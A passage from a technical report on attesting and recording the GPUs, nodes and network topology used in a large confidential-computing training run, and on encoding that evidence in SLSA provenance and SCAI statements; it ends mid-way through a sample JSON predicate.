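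Keeping only a token's overall status would also lose information needed if a flaw later turns out to matter. In the draft's sample token, the TDX part lists the platform's firmware as out of date and includes two Intel security advisories, yet both that part and the whole token have the status "affirming".

Two of the draft's assumptions fit training badly. The first is that the hardware never changes after the provider sets up the VM, but engineers will replace faulty GPUs during a 54-day run. The draft treats adding a GPU to a running VM as a breach that the platform must block, and a result describes the hardware only at the moment of collection. The developer can restart the VM and collect the identities again after each change, so that every result has its own start and end dates.

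The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data with each other over links such as NVLink, which is harder to work around. This assumption fits the mode in which each VM has a single GPU, because NVIDIA does not support direct exchange between GPUs in that mode. Alibaba Cloud similarly describes a firewall on the GPU's NVLink connection that stops other GPUs from reading its memory. However, training on the example node depends on GPUs sharing confidential data over these links.

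A developer could still use the token format for the example run, because most of the claims remain accurate. But the "true" in ear_all_submods_bound would be based on a trust model that the run does not satisfy. The developer should record that the node ran in Protected PCIe mode and attach the switch evidence and the data for the topology check, neither of which the profile includes.

A developer that owns its servers could instead use the single signed token per server proposed in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026). The lead component, a security chip on the server called the platform root of trust, signs its own measurements and a digest of the evidence from each device, including GPUs and network adapters. Every device must use the same nonce where it can, and the verifier still has to check each device's own signature.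 The chip's stable ueid would give each node an identifier that does not depend on the processor maker.

The operator labels each position, for example env.gpu.0 or env.nic.0. The labels are convenient for a record, but the signature does not prove that they are correct or that the list is complete, so someone has to compare the token with a trusted list of the devices that belong in that server. Sun and colleagues also exclude proof of the physical slot and leave attestation by tenants to other work. The draft is a first version from September 2026, so the example developer could copy its design now but should not expect verifiers to support it.

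A third draft, *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), specifies a token with which a GPU or network adapter can prove its identity and firmware state to the confidential VM that will use it. Sun and colleagues allow a server's token to include this device token.

### Blackwell, rack-scale systems and other accelerators

The identity claims look much the same on Blackwell GPUs. Intel's sample token, which is from that generation, includes a ueid, a hardware model and firmware versions. Software that reads the certificates directly may need changes, because the H100's device identity certificate corresponds to the boot code of the GPU's system processor, whereas the sample token by Kostal and colleagues attaches a Blackwell chip's ueid to a different security processor.

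The topology check differs more. Protected PCIe is available only for air-cooled Hopper systems. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited a confidential VM to one B200. By June 2026, Intel listed attestation of several B200s in one request. Intel's sample token lacks the PDI claims, so a developer with B200 nodes should check real attestation evidence before promising a record of which GPUs share a node.

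The software that configures the NVLink network runs either on the host or inside the VM, depending on the GPU generation, according to a reply in *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. If it runs on the host, the VM's measurements do not cover it, and evidence about the NVLink network has to come from another source.

Rack-scale systems such as the NVL72 house the GPUs and the switches that connect them in separate trays. NVIDIA calls these compute trays, which also contain processors and network devices, and switch trays. A VM on one compute tray would detect only a few of the 72 GPUs in the NVLink domain, so evidence from one node cannot describe the whole domain.

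The switch tray has identities of its own. NVIDIA lists five parts that produce evidence:

- the management controller
- a programmable logic chip
- the firmware of the tray's processor
- the NVSwitch firmware
- a security chip that covers the start-up software of the switch's operating system

Each identity key has a certificate chain leading to an NVIDIA authority. The rack operator is probably best placed to collect this evidence, and a tenant would depend on the operator to supply it. Network adapters can provide evidence too. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the BlueField-3, the NVLink6 switch and three generations of ConnectX adapters.

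Identities for other makers' accelerators are harder to use. AMD advertises device attestation for recent Instinct GPUs but publishes less documentation than NVIDIA. Google describes remote attestation that lets a user's device check its Private AI Compute service, which runs on Google's TPUs. This is different from giving a customer a certificate for every TPU in a training run. A developer that trains on AMD GPUs or TPUs should ask for a sample certificate before committing to a device manifest.

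### How long each identifier lasts

In the table, "evidence" means the original signed reports and certificates, and "result" means the verifier's token. Anyone who receives the full evidence can usually read more than someone who receives only the result.

| Identifier | What it names | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU device identity certificate | One GPU | Life of the GPU | Holders of the GPU evidence |
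| GPU ueid | One GPU | Permanent under the standard | Holders of NVIDIA's or Intel's result |
| GPU attestation public key | One GPU with one set of measured firmware | Until that firmware changes | Holders of the evidence; holders of the result if the verifier includes it |
| hwmodel | A chip design | Permanent, but shared by many GPUs | Holders of the result |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Software and firmware releases | Until the next update | Holders of the result |
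| NVSwitch ueid | One switch | Permanent under the standard | Holders of the switch result |
| PDIs | Connections between GPUs and switches | NVIDIA's claim lists give no lifetime | Holders of a version 3.0 result that includes them |
| Intel PPID | One processor or multi-processor platform | Does not change with firmware | Holders of the PCK certificate |
| Intel platform instance ID | One multi-processor server | Until someone sets up the platform again | Holders of the result or the PCK certificate |
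| AMD chip ID | One processor | Life of the processor | Holders of the evidence, unless the provider hides it |
| AMD VCEK | One processor with one set of firmware versions | Until a firmware update | Holders of the evidence |
| AMD VLEK | A cloud provider's fleet | Until the provider changes the key or updates firmware | Holders of the evidence |
| AMD report ID | One running VM | Until the VM stops | Holders of the evidence |
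| Cloud VM ID | One VM as the provider defines it | As long as the provider keeps the VM, possibly on several servers | The provider and holders of the result |
| Launch measurement | A software image and its settings | As long as the developer uses that image | Holders of the result or the evidence |

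## Counting nodes and describing topology over a whole run

The identities collected from a node describe it at the moment of collection. The record of a 54-day run must also show which nodes were working at each point, because machines fail and operators replace them.

### Allocated, active and distinct nodes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a run of this size, on about 16,000 H100s, that had 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades, and attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a later study of Meta's research clusters, projects a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs. That would be 720 failures in 54 days, though those clusters used the older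 A100. It is reasonable to expect several hundred interruptions in the example run.

When one node fails, the whole job usually stops. The operators restart or replace the node, then resume from the last checkpoint. Suppose the example run has 787,500 steps, averaging six seconds each, and a node fails after step 300,120, when the last checkpoint was at step 300,000. The cluster then computes 120 steps a second time, perhaps with different nodes, so a step number alone does not identify which machines did the work. Only the second attempt affects the final weights.

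"How many nodes did the run use?" has at least three correct answers:

- Allocated nodes are those that the scheduler, the software that assigns machines to jobs, has reserved for the run at a given time. They include idle spares.
- Active nodes are those that contributed to a particular step.
- Distinct nodes are all the different nodes that were active at any point in the run.

Suppose the scheduler in the example reserves 2,080 nodes at a time, with 2,048 active and 32 as spares. Over the 54 days, 65 nodes that were not in the original 2,048 replace failed ones, so the run uses 2,113 distinct nodes with 16,904 GPUs. Technicians also replace 20 GPUs inside nodes that later return to the run, which brings the total to 16,924 distinct GPUs.

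A tenant checking a bill needs the allocated count, and an engineer looking for a defective GPU needs the full list of distinct GPUs. Anyone estimating computation needs the active count, because multiplying 16,924 GPUs by 54 days gives 21.9 million GPU-hours, which is about 3% too many. The error would be larger in a cluster that replaced more machines.

### Building the device manifest

A device manifest lists the GPUs, confidential VMs and nodes in a run, with the interval in which each took part. The developer can build it from a membership log, which is a dated list of nodes joining and leaving. A controller program, ideally in its own confidential VM, would keep the log as follows:

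1. Before a node joins, its VM creates a new key pair. The controller sends a nonce, and the VM collects the GPU and switch reports. The VM includes its public key in the hash that the processor signs.
2. A verifier checks the evidence. The controller saves the evidence and the result, then issues a certificate for the node's key.
3. When the node starts work, the controller logs the time, the first training step and the attempt number, which goes up by one whenever the job restarts.
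4. When the node fails or an operator removes it, the controller logs the time, the last completed step and the reason.
5. If the VM restarts, the node repeats the first three steps with a new key.
6. When the final checkpoint is complete, each node that wrote part of it computes the digest of that part inside its VM and signs it. The controller logs the digests, closes the open intervals and signs the log.

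The key connects the attestation to the training job by letting the other nodes require a signature from the same VM that produced the evidence. Without the key, the log would contain a genuine node's response to the nonce, but a different machine could have joined the job afterwards.

If the job restarts while a VM keeps running, the VM's key is still valid. Attesting every node again is worthwhile anyway, because it gives the record a recent date for each one. At Meta's rate of interruption, that means about 954,000 node attestations over the run. The machines can do most of this work in parallel. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) needed about one second to attest a VM with a single H100.

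Relying on an outside verifier is a bigger problem. If the verifier is unavailable for an hour after a restart, waiting for it wastes 16,384 GPU-hours. The developer could let nodes start after a local check and submit the saved evidence later, as long as the manifest includes the date of each check.

One entry in the manifest covers one node for one unbroken interval. For an invented node 17, it could look like this:

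```
node            developer's label: n0017
attempt         179
steps           300,001 to 303,480
time            day 21, 14:05 to 19:48
reason_left     GPU memory error
platform        processor or server identifier
vm              VM identifier and launch measurement
node_key        hash of the VM's public key
gpus            eight entries: ueid, driver UUID, chip design
switches        four entries: ueid
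firmware        versions for the GPUs, switches and processor
evidence        digests of the signed reports, with the nonce
result          digest of the verifier's token, with its date
certificates    times of first issue and last renewal
outputs         digests of any checkpoint files the node wrote
topology        connections, each marked with its status
```

An engineer tracing a defective GPU can search for its ueid to find every interval in which it was used, then check the attempt number to see whether the developer later discarded any steps from those intervals.

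The log also needs protection against later editing. *Atlas* keeps its records in an append-only Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which changing an old entry also changes the value at the top. It also places the hash of each input's record inside the record of the output. A training log could do the same with checkpoints, so that each checkpoint's entry contains the hash of the one before it. (Hashing the manifest into a commitment, so that the developer can reveal parts of it, is a separate step.)

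Neither technique helps if the controller never writes an entry. A reader therefore needs the log, the controller's launch measurement, and some reason to trust the measured software.

### Attested connections between nodes

A certificate for each node is most useful if the other nodes require it. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes such a design for Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on clusters. Its authors work for Confidential.ai, which develops the system.

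In C8s, each workload creates a key inside a confidential VM, and the hardware report contains a digest of the public key. A certificate service, which also runs in a confidential VM, verifies this report and any GPU evidence, then issues a certificate for the key. When two workloads connect, each presents its certificate, and they encrypt the traffic between them. Neither has to check the other's hardware evidence because the certificate service has already done so.

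The certificates last for hours, and renewing one requires a new attestation. If the operator raises the minimum firmware version, a node with older firmware cannot renew and drops out when its certificate expires. C8s needs no separate system for revoking certificates.

These certificate renewals would give a training record regular evidence between a node's joining and leaving. If certificates in the example cluster lasted six hours, each of the 2,048 active places would need 216 over 54 days, or about 442,000 in total. If node 17 vanished without a logged departure, its last certificate would narrow the time of its departure to a six-hour window. A certificate shows only that a node was allowed to connect, so the training software still has to log which steps the node worked on.

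Attested connections also help show that the manifest is complete. If the measured training software refuses any connection without a certificate, a GPU outside the system cannot directly exchange results with the nodes inside it. The certificate service's list then includes every node that took part, though it may also include nodes that did not. This depends on someone examining the training software and confirming that it has no other way to exchange data.

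Two details of C8s affect a long run. The service keeps its signing key only in protected memory, so if every copy of the service fails at once, the operator must create a new key and all the nodes must attest again. The manifest would then have to list both keys. The service also provides only the current and previous lists of approved software, and Asad and colleagues leave a full history to future work. A developer that updates its software several times in 54 days should therefore archive each list.

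### The cost of confidential mode across many GPUs

C8s encrypts ordinary TCP traffic, but large training clusters normally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets network adapters read and write memory without passing the data through the CPU. The fastest form, GPUDirect RDMA, moves data directly between the adapter and GPU memory.

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data sent over the network between GPUs on different servers has to pass through both servers' processors. On their B200 machine, large encrypted transfers between a processor and a GPU ran at about 10 GB/s in one test. Elsewhere they give 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without confidential mode. Adding processor threads did not help, because each GPU's encryption used only about one core.

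The effect on a run like the example is unknown, because their training tests used a single server. They measured these times per training step:

| Model and number format | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

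A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. The H100s in the example do not encrypt NVLink traffic, so this increase would not apply to them, but their traffic between nodes would still take the slower route. If the total slowdown were 13%, a 54-day run would take 61 days.

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, would let a confidential VM use a GPU and a network adapter directly, with their traffic protected. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make GPUDirect RDMA possible again, but their system did not yet support it.

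### What hardware can show about the network

The manifest should give each topology field one of three labels, based on the evidence that supports it. "Attested" means a device, or software that a device has measured, signed a statement of the fact. "Inferred" means someone worked it out from observations such as transfer times. "Declared" means the developer or cloud provider stated it without further evidence.

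Inside an H100 node, a verifier can confirm the NVLink connections by comparing the GPU and switch reports, but switch evidence covers less in rack-scale systems. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the switch trays of the GB200 generation, whose signed measurements do not include the link layout. A reader cannot tell from these measurements which GPUs were connected to a switch.

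NVIDIA lets the requester of switch evidence supply a nonce. In one interface the nonce is optional, and the tray's management controller generates one if it is missing. A training record should always use the verifier's own nonce.

Evidence for the wider network is weaker still. Even if two network adapters are genuine, their evidence does not prove that a particular cable or switch connects them. The layout usually comes from the scheduler or network-management software. In InfiniBand networks, for example, a program called the subnet manager discovers the switches and links. Its map is better evidence than a planning diagram because it describes the working network, but the devices do not sign it.

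C8s places the network and the scheduler outside its trust boundary. A compromised scheduler can stop the job, but it cannot obtain certificates for software that the operator has not approved. This protects the data but does not confirm the layout. An organisation that runs its own scheduler can also put it in a confidential VM, as Edgeless Systems' Constellation does for a whole Kubernetes cluster. A reader would then know which software produced the layout, but any rack labels that an operator typed in by hand would still be only declared.

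For the example cluster, the labels could be:

| Topology field | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which GPUs share an NVLink domain | Attested | GPU and switch reports |
| Which network adapters a node has | Attested if the developer collects their evidence; otherwise declared | Adapter certificates or an equipment list |
| Which nodes connected to one another | Attested | Connection logs signed by measured software |
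| Which nodes share a network switch | Inferred | Subnet manager's map |
| Speed between two nodes | Inferred | Timed transfers |
| Number of switch tiers and cabling plan | Declared | Developer's network design |
| Which building each node is in | Declared | Developer's equipment list |

A field's label can change during the run. If engineers replace a node and do not collect evidence from its new adapters, the label on the adapter field changes to "declared" for the interval without that evidence.

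### How far existing systems go

*Atlas* tested its prototype by fine-tuning two small language models, with less than 8% overhead. The prototype used Intel TDX for attestation, and the paper describes supporting GPUs and other accelerators as difficult. To cover several training nodes, the prototype would need new ways for the nodes to attest to one another and to verify their communication and state synchronisation.

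Chantasantitam and colleagues' system runs a training job in a TDX VM with one H100 and produces signed evidence that connects the finished model to the training data, the settings and the GPU's own attestation. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a collection of books. The overhead was 0.014% when the data fitted in protected memory. When the software had to read records from an untrusted disk and hash each one, training time rose from 401 to 425 minutes, an overhead of 5.61%.

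Their method of hashing the data could be useful when training runs on many nodes. Training software reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would change with the order. They instead use a multiset hash, which turns each record and its index into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, and several nodes can each compute part of the product.

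If three records have the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product of the numbers is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. Node A reads the first and third records, so its product is 21, which leaves 10. Node B reads the second and has 5. Multiplying 10 by 5 gives 50, which also leaves 6. Anyone can combine the two results and compare the answer with the expected value for the whole dataset, no matter which node read which record. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime.

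A restart can make this comparison fail even though nobody changed the data. If node B rereads its record after a failure, the combined product becomes 250, which leaves a remainder of 8. The nodes would have to save their partial products at each checkpoint. The developer could then use the attempt numbers in the manifest to drop the products from discarded steps.

Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that nodes could combine their hashes, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work because of open questions about verification and corrupted nodes. They also assume that the model's weights fit in the GPU's memory, whereas a very large model has to be divided among many GPUs. They cite one system that covers several machines, VerifiableFL, which uses confidential VMs for federated learning. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send updates to be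 combined, exchanging data far less often than the nodes of a training cluster do.

C8s is the closest of these designs to what the example needs. Asad and colleagues list training among its uses, but their paper describes only the architecture and gives no measurements from a training run. A developer building the full manifest would combine parts that others have mostly described or tested separately, and should try the combination on a small cluster before relying on it for 2,048 nodes.

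### From the manifest to GPU-hours and FLOP

The manifest can support an estimate of how much computation went into the model. For the example run, the calculation is:

```
16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours           = 21.2 million GPU-hours
21.2 million hours × 3,600 s × 989 TFLOP/s = 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed
7.6 × 10^25 × 40% utilization              = 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP
```

One TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP per second, and 989 TFLOP/s is the H100's rated maximum for ordinary 16-bit training arithmetic. Utilization is the share of that maximum the training job achieves. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.

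The number of GPUs has the best support, because the manifest contains evidence for each one. The hours are also fairly well supported, since the attestations and certificate renewals confirm at regular intervals that a node was present. The developer should add up the logged intervals for active nodes instead of multiplying one count by 54 days.

If each of the 466 interruptions caused 15 minutes of waiting and repeated work, the run would lose 116.5 hours, or 9% of its time, and the useful total would fall to 19.3 million GPU-hours. If the 40% utilization applies only to useful time, the estimate falls to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If it is an average over the whole 54 days, the original estimate is correct. The record needs to state which period the utilization figure covers.

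The rated speed comes from a data sheet, and the manifest only partly shows which data sheet applies. The H20, a reduced version of the H100, shares its chip design but is rated at about 148 TFLOP/s. A cluster of H20s would have performed about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the same utilization, below the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold, while the H100 estimate is well above it. The rated speed also depends on the number format, and the H100's doubles for 8-bit arithmetic. A reader therefore needs to know the exact product and the training settings as well as the chip design.

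Nothing in the device evidence supports the 40% utilization figure, because a GPU's identity and firmware are the same whether it is working hard or waiting for data. Monitoring software is a poor substitute. Asad and Grunseid found that it could show 100% utilization for a GPU in confidential mode that was running more slowly after an earlier job had left it in a bad state. NVIDIA also disables detailed GPU profiling in this mode to prevent leaks. The developer would have to calculate utilization from the time per step and the work in each step, and label the result as declared unless measured software signed the step log.

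Without a trustworthy utilization figure, a complete manifest still gives an upper limit of 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 16-bit training, or twice that for 8-bit. A reader can narrow the range without hardware data by using the common approximation that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). If the example model has 400 billion parameters and each of the 787,500 steps processes 16 million tokens, the total is 12.6 trillion tokens and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The reader can count the parameters in the checkpoint but must take the number of tokens from the training log. If the two estimates differed widely, the reader could ask about missing GPUs, an overstated utilization figure or a wrong token count.

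## Placing the record in SLSA and in-toto fields

By the end of the run, the example developer has a device manifest, a file of verifier results, an archive of signed reports and a few totals. SLSA provenance has no field for hardware, but several of its fields accept free-form data and could hold a device list. These fields differ in who controls the value and whether readers are supposed to check it. Putting a device list in the wrong field can cause a reader's software to reject a good checkpoint or accept a bad one.

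### The builder fields

The builder.id field is a URI for the build platform. SLSA makes it the sole basis for deciding a checkpoint's build level, from 1 to 3 (the strictest). Readers must also accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so in practice their software compares the signing key and the ID with a short list that its owner has approved.

If a platform has modes with different security, each mode must have its own builder.id and should have its own signing identity. The example cluster can run the same 2,048 nodes in Protected PCIe mode or in ordinary mode, without confidential-computing protection, so the developer needs two IDs. It should also use two signing keys. If the modes shared a key, an attacker who took over an ordinary job might be able to sign a record that carries the Protected PCIe ID. One safeguard is to release the Protected PCIe key only to a controller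 whose VM has passed attestation.

A run that changes mode partway through is harder to describe. Suppose the engineers turn off confidential mode for a week so that the network adapters can again read GPU memory directly. The predicate holds only one builder.id, so the developer can either use the ordinary ID for the whole run or split the run into three builds, each of which lists the previous build's last checkpoint as a dependency. Splitting preserves the stronger claim for the confidential parts, but it can mislead someone who reads only the last record. An artifact's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so that reader would see the confidential ID and miss the week recorded under the ordinary one.

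Under SLSA, the URI should lead to documentation that explains what the ID covers, which level the platform claims, how accurate and complete each field is, and how to interpret any extra fields. The example developer can use this documentation to define "attested node" and say whether the manifest includes every node that took part.

The builder's version field maps the names of platform components to version strings. It suits the controller and the scheduler, but it is awkward for anything that changes during the run. If the engineers upgrade the GPU driver on day 20, "gpu-driver" can still have only one value. The developer can use a separate name for each period or record the history only in the manifest.

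The builderDependencies field is for things that the platform's control software uses outside the workload. They should not affect the build, though they may affect the security guarantees or how the platform generates provenance. A verifier service fits this description, but GPUs do not, because they run the workload and their arithmetic determines the weights. A scheduler is a borderline case because it normally only decides where work runs, but the layout can change rounding and therefore the final weights. A reasonable compromise is to list the scheduler's software in builderDependencies and record its placement rule with the parameters.

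### The inputs to the run

The buildDefinition object should contain everything needed to start the build. Its buildType field identifies a template, and SLSA recommends putting anything that is the same for every build in the template's documentation. If every node on the cluster has eight GPUs, that number does not need to appear in each record.

The externalParameters field contains the values that the platform's user chose. Readers must check these values because the user may be untrustworthy, and at level 3 the list must be complete, so it should be short. The developer can keep settings such as the learning rate and batch size in a configuration file next to the training code, so that checking the code's commit also covers them.

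A hardware request, such as "2,048 nodes with H100s", belongs in externalParameters if the team that ordered the run chose it, but the particular GPUs that the scheduler picked do not belong there.

The resolvedDependencies field lists the artifacts that the build needed. For the example run, these are the training code, an index of the dataset and the VM images. There are two images because the engineers upgraded the driver, which is part of the image.

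### From environment to internalParameters

The remaining input field, internalParameters, contains values that the platform set. Its history helps explain why it is a poor place for a device list, although it looks like the natural one.

The invocation.environment field in version 0.2 of SLSA provenance was for inputs that the builder controlled and that someone might need to reproduce the build. Policies were not usually expected to evaluate these inputs. Builders were supposed to keep the field small and leave out details such as the hostname, so a list of 16,924 GPUs would have gone against that advice.

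SLSA version 1.0 renamed the environment field internalParameters and, according to the specification, changed its meaning slightly. It also removed the flag that let a builder claim this field was complete, so readers now have to look for that guarantee in the documentation that builder.id points to.

A long training run fits the new field badly because parameters describe how to start a build, and on day 1 nobody knows which 65 spare nodes will replace failed ones. The planned layout and the number of spares are parameters, but the list of devices that took part is a product of the run.

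The larger problem is that readers have to trust the platform for any device list in internalParameters, since SLSA does not require them to verify that field. The developer collected signatures from 16,924 GPUs so that outsiders would have to trust the platform less, but copying only the identifiers into the field omits those signatures. A treaty inspector would therefore learn little from the list, though the developer's own engineers can still search it for a faulty GPU.

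### Pointing to the evidence

A better approach is to keep the manifest and the evidence in separate files and put their digests in the predicate. The byproducts field is for files other than the build's output that someone may need later. SLSA's guidance is to list only files likely to be useful and hard to reproduce. The manifest qualifies because nobody can repeat the run just to regenerate it.

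SLSA already uses this approach for build configurations. Version 0.2 allowed the full configuration inside the provenance. The current format recommends recording its digest instead, which goes in byproducts if the configuration is not a top-level input. Separate files make even more sense for hardware evidence because it can take up so much space. If the developer attests every node after each of 466 interruptions, and each node's reports take up 50 kilobytes, the archive will be about 48 gigabytes.

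Each byproduct entry is a resource descriptor, in-toto's standard format for pointing to a file. The *ResourceDescriptor field type specification* requires at least one of a URI, a digest or the content itself. The developer should always include a digest, because a URI alone would let someone replace the file later. A plain digest suits a manifest that readers will receive whole, but a developer who wants to reveal only parts can use a salted commitment instead.

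The manifest contains the digests of the checkpoint files, and the provenance contains the digest of the manifest. The developer must therefore finish the manifest before signing the provenance, and the manifest cannot include the provenance's digest.

A reader who has the files can check the hardware signatures directly. But SLSA doesn't require readers to open a byproduct, and most verification software will probably ignore the field. A developer that wants software to act on the hardware evidence needs to make an explicit claim about it.

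### A separate statement in SCAI format

Several in-toto statements can have the same subject, so a verifier can issue its own statement about the checkpoint alongside the developer's provenance. The verifier can do this months later, for example if it rechecks the evidence after someone discovers a firmware flaw, and the developer does not have to sign the provenance again.

Melara (2022), in *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)*, proposed a format that suits this purpose. Melara, a researcher at Intel, argued that formats such as SLSA provenance gave only coarse information about how an artifact was made and too little evidence to support claims about the process. A SCAI predicate is a list of assertions, each with an attribute (a short text label) and, optionally, a target, conditions and evidence. In one of Melara's examples, the attribute is "ATTESTED HARDWARE", the target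 is a program, and the evidence is a hardware attestation identified by its digest.

For the example run, an outside verifier could sign this predicate, with the checkpoint's digests as the statement's subject:

```
{
  "attributes": [{
    "attribute": "AT_LEAST_2000_ATTESTED_NODES",
    // The file that the claim describes
    "target": {
      "name": "device-manifest",
      "digest": { "sha256": "91c4..." }
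    },
    // What the verifier required before it counted a node
    "conditions": {
      "type": "tag:verifier.example,2026:node-policy/v7",
      "scope": "every interval that contributed to the checkpoint"
    },
    // The signed reports and certificates
    "evidence": {
      "name": "attestation-evidence",
      "digest": { "sha256": "5b07..." }
    }
  }],
  "producer": {
    "uri": "tag:modeldev.example,2026:cluster-a/protected-pcie"
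  }
}
```

The label states a threshold because simple policy software may only test whether two strings match, and so could not determine that "2048 attested nodes" satisfies a minimum of 2,000. The verifier compares the count with the minimum and signs the result.

SCAI lets the producer and the reader decide what each label means. Two verifiers could write "ATTESTED HARDWARE" when one had checked GPUs, switches and VMs and the other only processors. The conditions object should therefore identify a published policy. Melara also recommends separate reports for claims about the producer, with the producer as the subject. However, a cluster has no digest, and readers look up statements by the digest of the file they downloaded. Using the checkpoint as the subject and the manifest as the target makes the statement easier to find.

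The SCAI predicate's type URI has also changed. *Simplify SCAI predicate TypeURI* (Melara, 2024) removed a redundant part of the URI and raised the minor version number, and the in-toto maintainers merged it that September. Some documentation, including Xygeni's *Attestation format*, still lists the old URI for version 0.2. Software that looks for one exact URI will miss statements that use the other, so the verifier and its readers should agree on which to use.

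The developer could also define a new predicate type with numeric fields for the node and GPU counts. in-toto accepts proposals for new types, and its maintainers vet the ones they publish. Until other developers adopt the new type, only custom software can read it. SCAI is the easier starting point, and the manifest can keep the same format if a dedicated predicate appears later.

### Extension fields and a minimum node count

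SLSA lets a platform add its own fields to any JSON object in the provenance. Each added field's name should consist of the vendor's name, an underscore and a field name, such as modeldev_minAttestedNodes. Standard names never contain an underscore, so an added field cannot clash with a standard one.

An extension must not change the meaning of any other field. Most software skips fields it does not recognise, and it should interpret the rest of the record as software that supports the extension would. If the developer used one builder.id for both modes and added "modeldev_confidential: false" to ordinary runs, software that skipped the extension would treat every ordinary run as confidential. This is another reason to use two builder IDs.

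Ignoring or deleting an extension should never cause a verifier to accept provenance it would otherwise reject. SLSA calls this the monotonic principle, and in-toto gives it as the reason software can safely ignore unknown fields.

A regulator might apply this to a rule that a checkpoint needs at least 2,000 attested nodes. Two ways of writing the rule give the same answer until the count is missing:

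| Count in the record | "Refuse if the count is below 2,000" | "Accept only if the count is 2,000 or more" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Accept | Accept |
| 1,900 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Missing | Accept | Refuse |

The first version breaks the monotonic principle. An outsider could not delete the field without invalidating the signature, but a developer with only 1,900 attested nodes could leave it out before signing. The second version fixes this problem.

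Fields that list problems are riskier because SLSA treats a missing field, a null value and an empty list as equivalent. Suppose the developer adds modeldev_failedNodes, and the regulator refuses any record in which the list has entries. If a record has no entries there, the regulator can't tell whether every node passed or nobody recorded the failures. A count of nodes that passed avoids this ambiguity.

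The regulator also has to specify how to count nodes. The example run used 2,113 distinct nodes, but a cluster that never had more than 1,500 working at once could reach the same total by replacing nodes during the run. A better measure is the lowest number of active nodes with a passing result in any interval that contributed to the final weights, which is 2,048 in the example.

The platform signs the provenance, so an extension field is only the platform's claim. A regulator that does not trust the developer should base its rule on the verifier's SCAI statement or count the nodes from the evidence. The developer might then withhold the statement. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* quotes a warning that signatures can show that nobody has tampered with a file but cannot guarantee that it arrives, so the regulator's software should refuse the checkpoint when the statement is missing.

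### Three places where a device list fails

Serial numbers do not belong in builder.id. The GitLab example in version 0.2 of the format does give an individual build machine its own ID, which can work when one machine does the whole build and stays in service for years. In the example run, technicians replace nodes and GPUs throughout the 54 days, so the ID would describe a set of devices that no other run shares. Every checkpoint would come from a builder that no reader had approved. Readers would have to refuse every checkpoint or approve any ID with the expected prefix, and approving by prefix would let an ordinary run pass as a confidential one if both IDs shared that prefix. With 48-digit identifiers like the one in Intel's sample token, the URI would also be more than 800,000 characters long.

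Readers would have to check a device list placed in externalParameters, but they have no expected serial numbers to compare it with. Verifiers should also reject external parameters they do not recognise, so a strict verifier would refuse the checkpoint. If the verifier's owner then configured it to accept any value in that field, a user could put a setting there that affected the training, and nobody would check it.

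Listing GPUs in resolvedDependencies causes problems for software that checks each dependency. A GPU has no digest, and hashing its certificate would identify only the certificate. SLSA also has a summary format in which a verifier can report how many dependencies reached each level. The example run would add 16,924 entries without build provenance to the handful that have it, and a policy that required provenance for every dependency would reject the checkpoint. Nor does the field guarantee that all hardware is listed. Even at level 3, it only has to be complete on a best-effort basis, so a developer could omit 1,000 GPUs and still meet the requirement.

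### A predicate for the example run

The following predicate fills every standard field. The developer must remove the explanatory comments after the double slashes because JSON does not allow comments. The digests are shortened. The invented identifiers are "tag" URIs, but a real buildType or builder.id should be an address that leads to documentation.

```
{
  "buildDefinition": {
    // The template for a pretraining run on this platform
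    "buildType": "tag:modeldev.example,2026:pretraining/v3",

    // Chosen by the team that ordered the run; readers check these
    "externalParameters": {
      "repository": "tag:modeldev.example,2026:repo/training",
      "ref": "refs/tags/run-31",
      "config": "runs/run-31.yaml",
      "hardwareProfile": "h100-2048-nodes-confidential"
    },

    // Chosen by the platform; useful for a rerun or an investigation
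    "internalParameters": {
      "spareNodes": "32",
      "placementRule": "placement-v7"
    },

    // Software and data that the run used, but no hardware
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      {
        "name": "training-code",
        "uri": "tag:modeldev.example,2026:repo/training@run-31",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "7d20..." }
      },
      {
        "name": "dataset-index",
        "digest": { "sha256": "c83e..." }
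      },
      {
        "name": "vm-image-before-driver-upgrade",
        "digest": { "sha256": "04af..." }
      },
      {
        "name": "vm-image-after-driver-upgrade",
        "digest": { "sha256": "e619..." }
      }
    ]
  },

  "runDetails": {
    "builder": {
      // This cluster in confidential mode; ordinary mode has another ID
      "id": "tag:modeldev.example,2026:cluster-a/protected-pcie",

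      // Services outside the training job
      "builderDependencies": [
        {
          "name": "scheduler",
          "digest": { "sha256": "3f5d..." }
        },
        {
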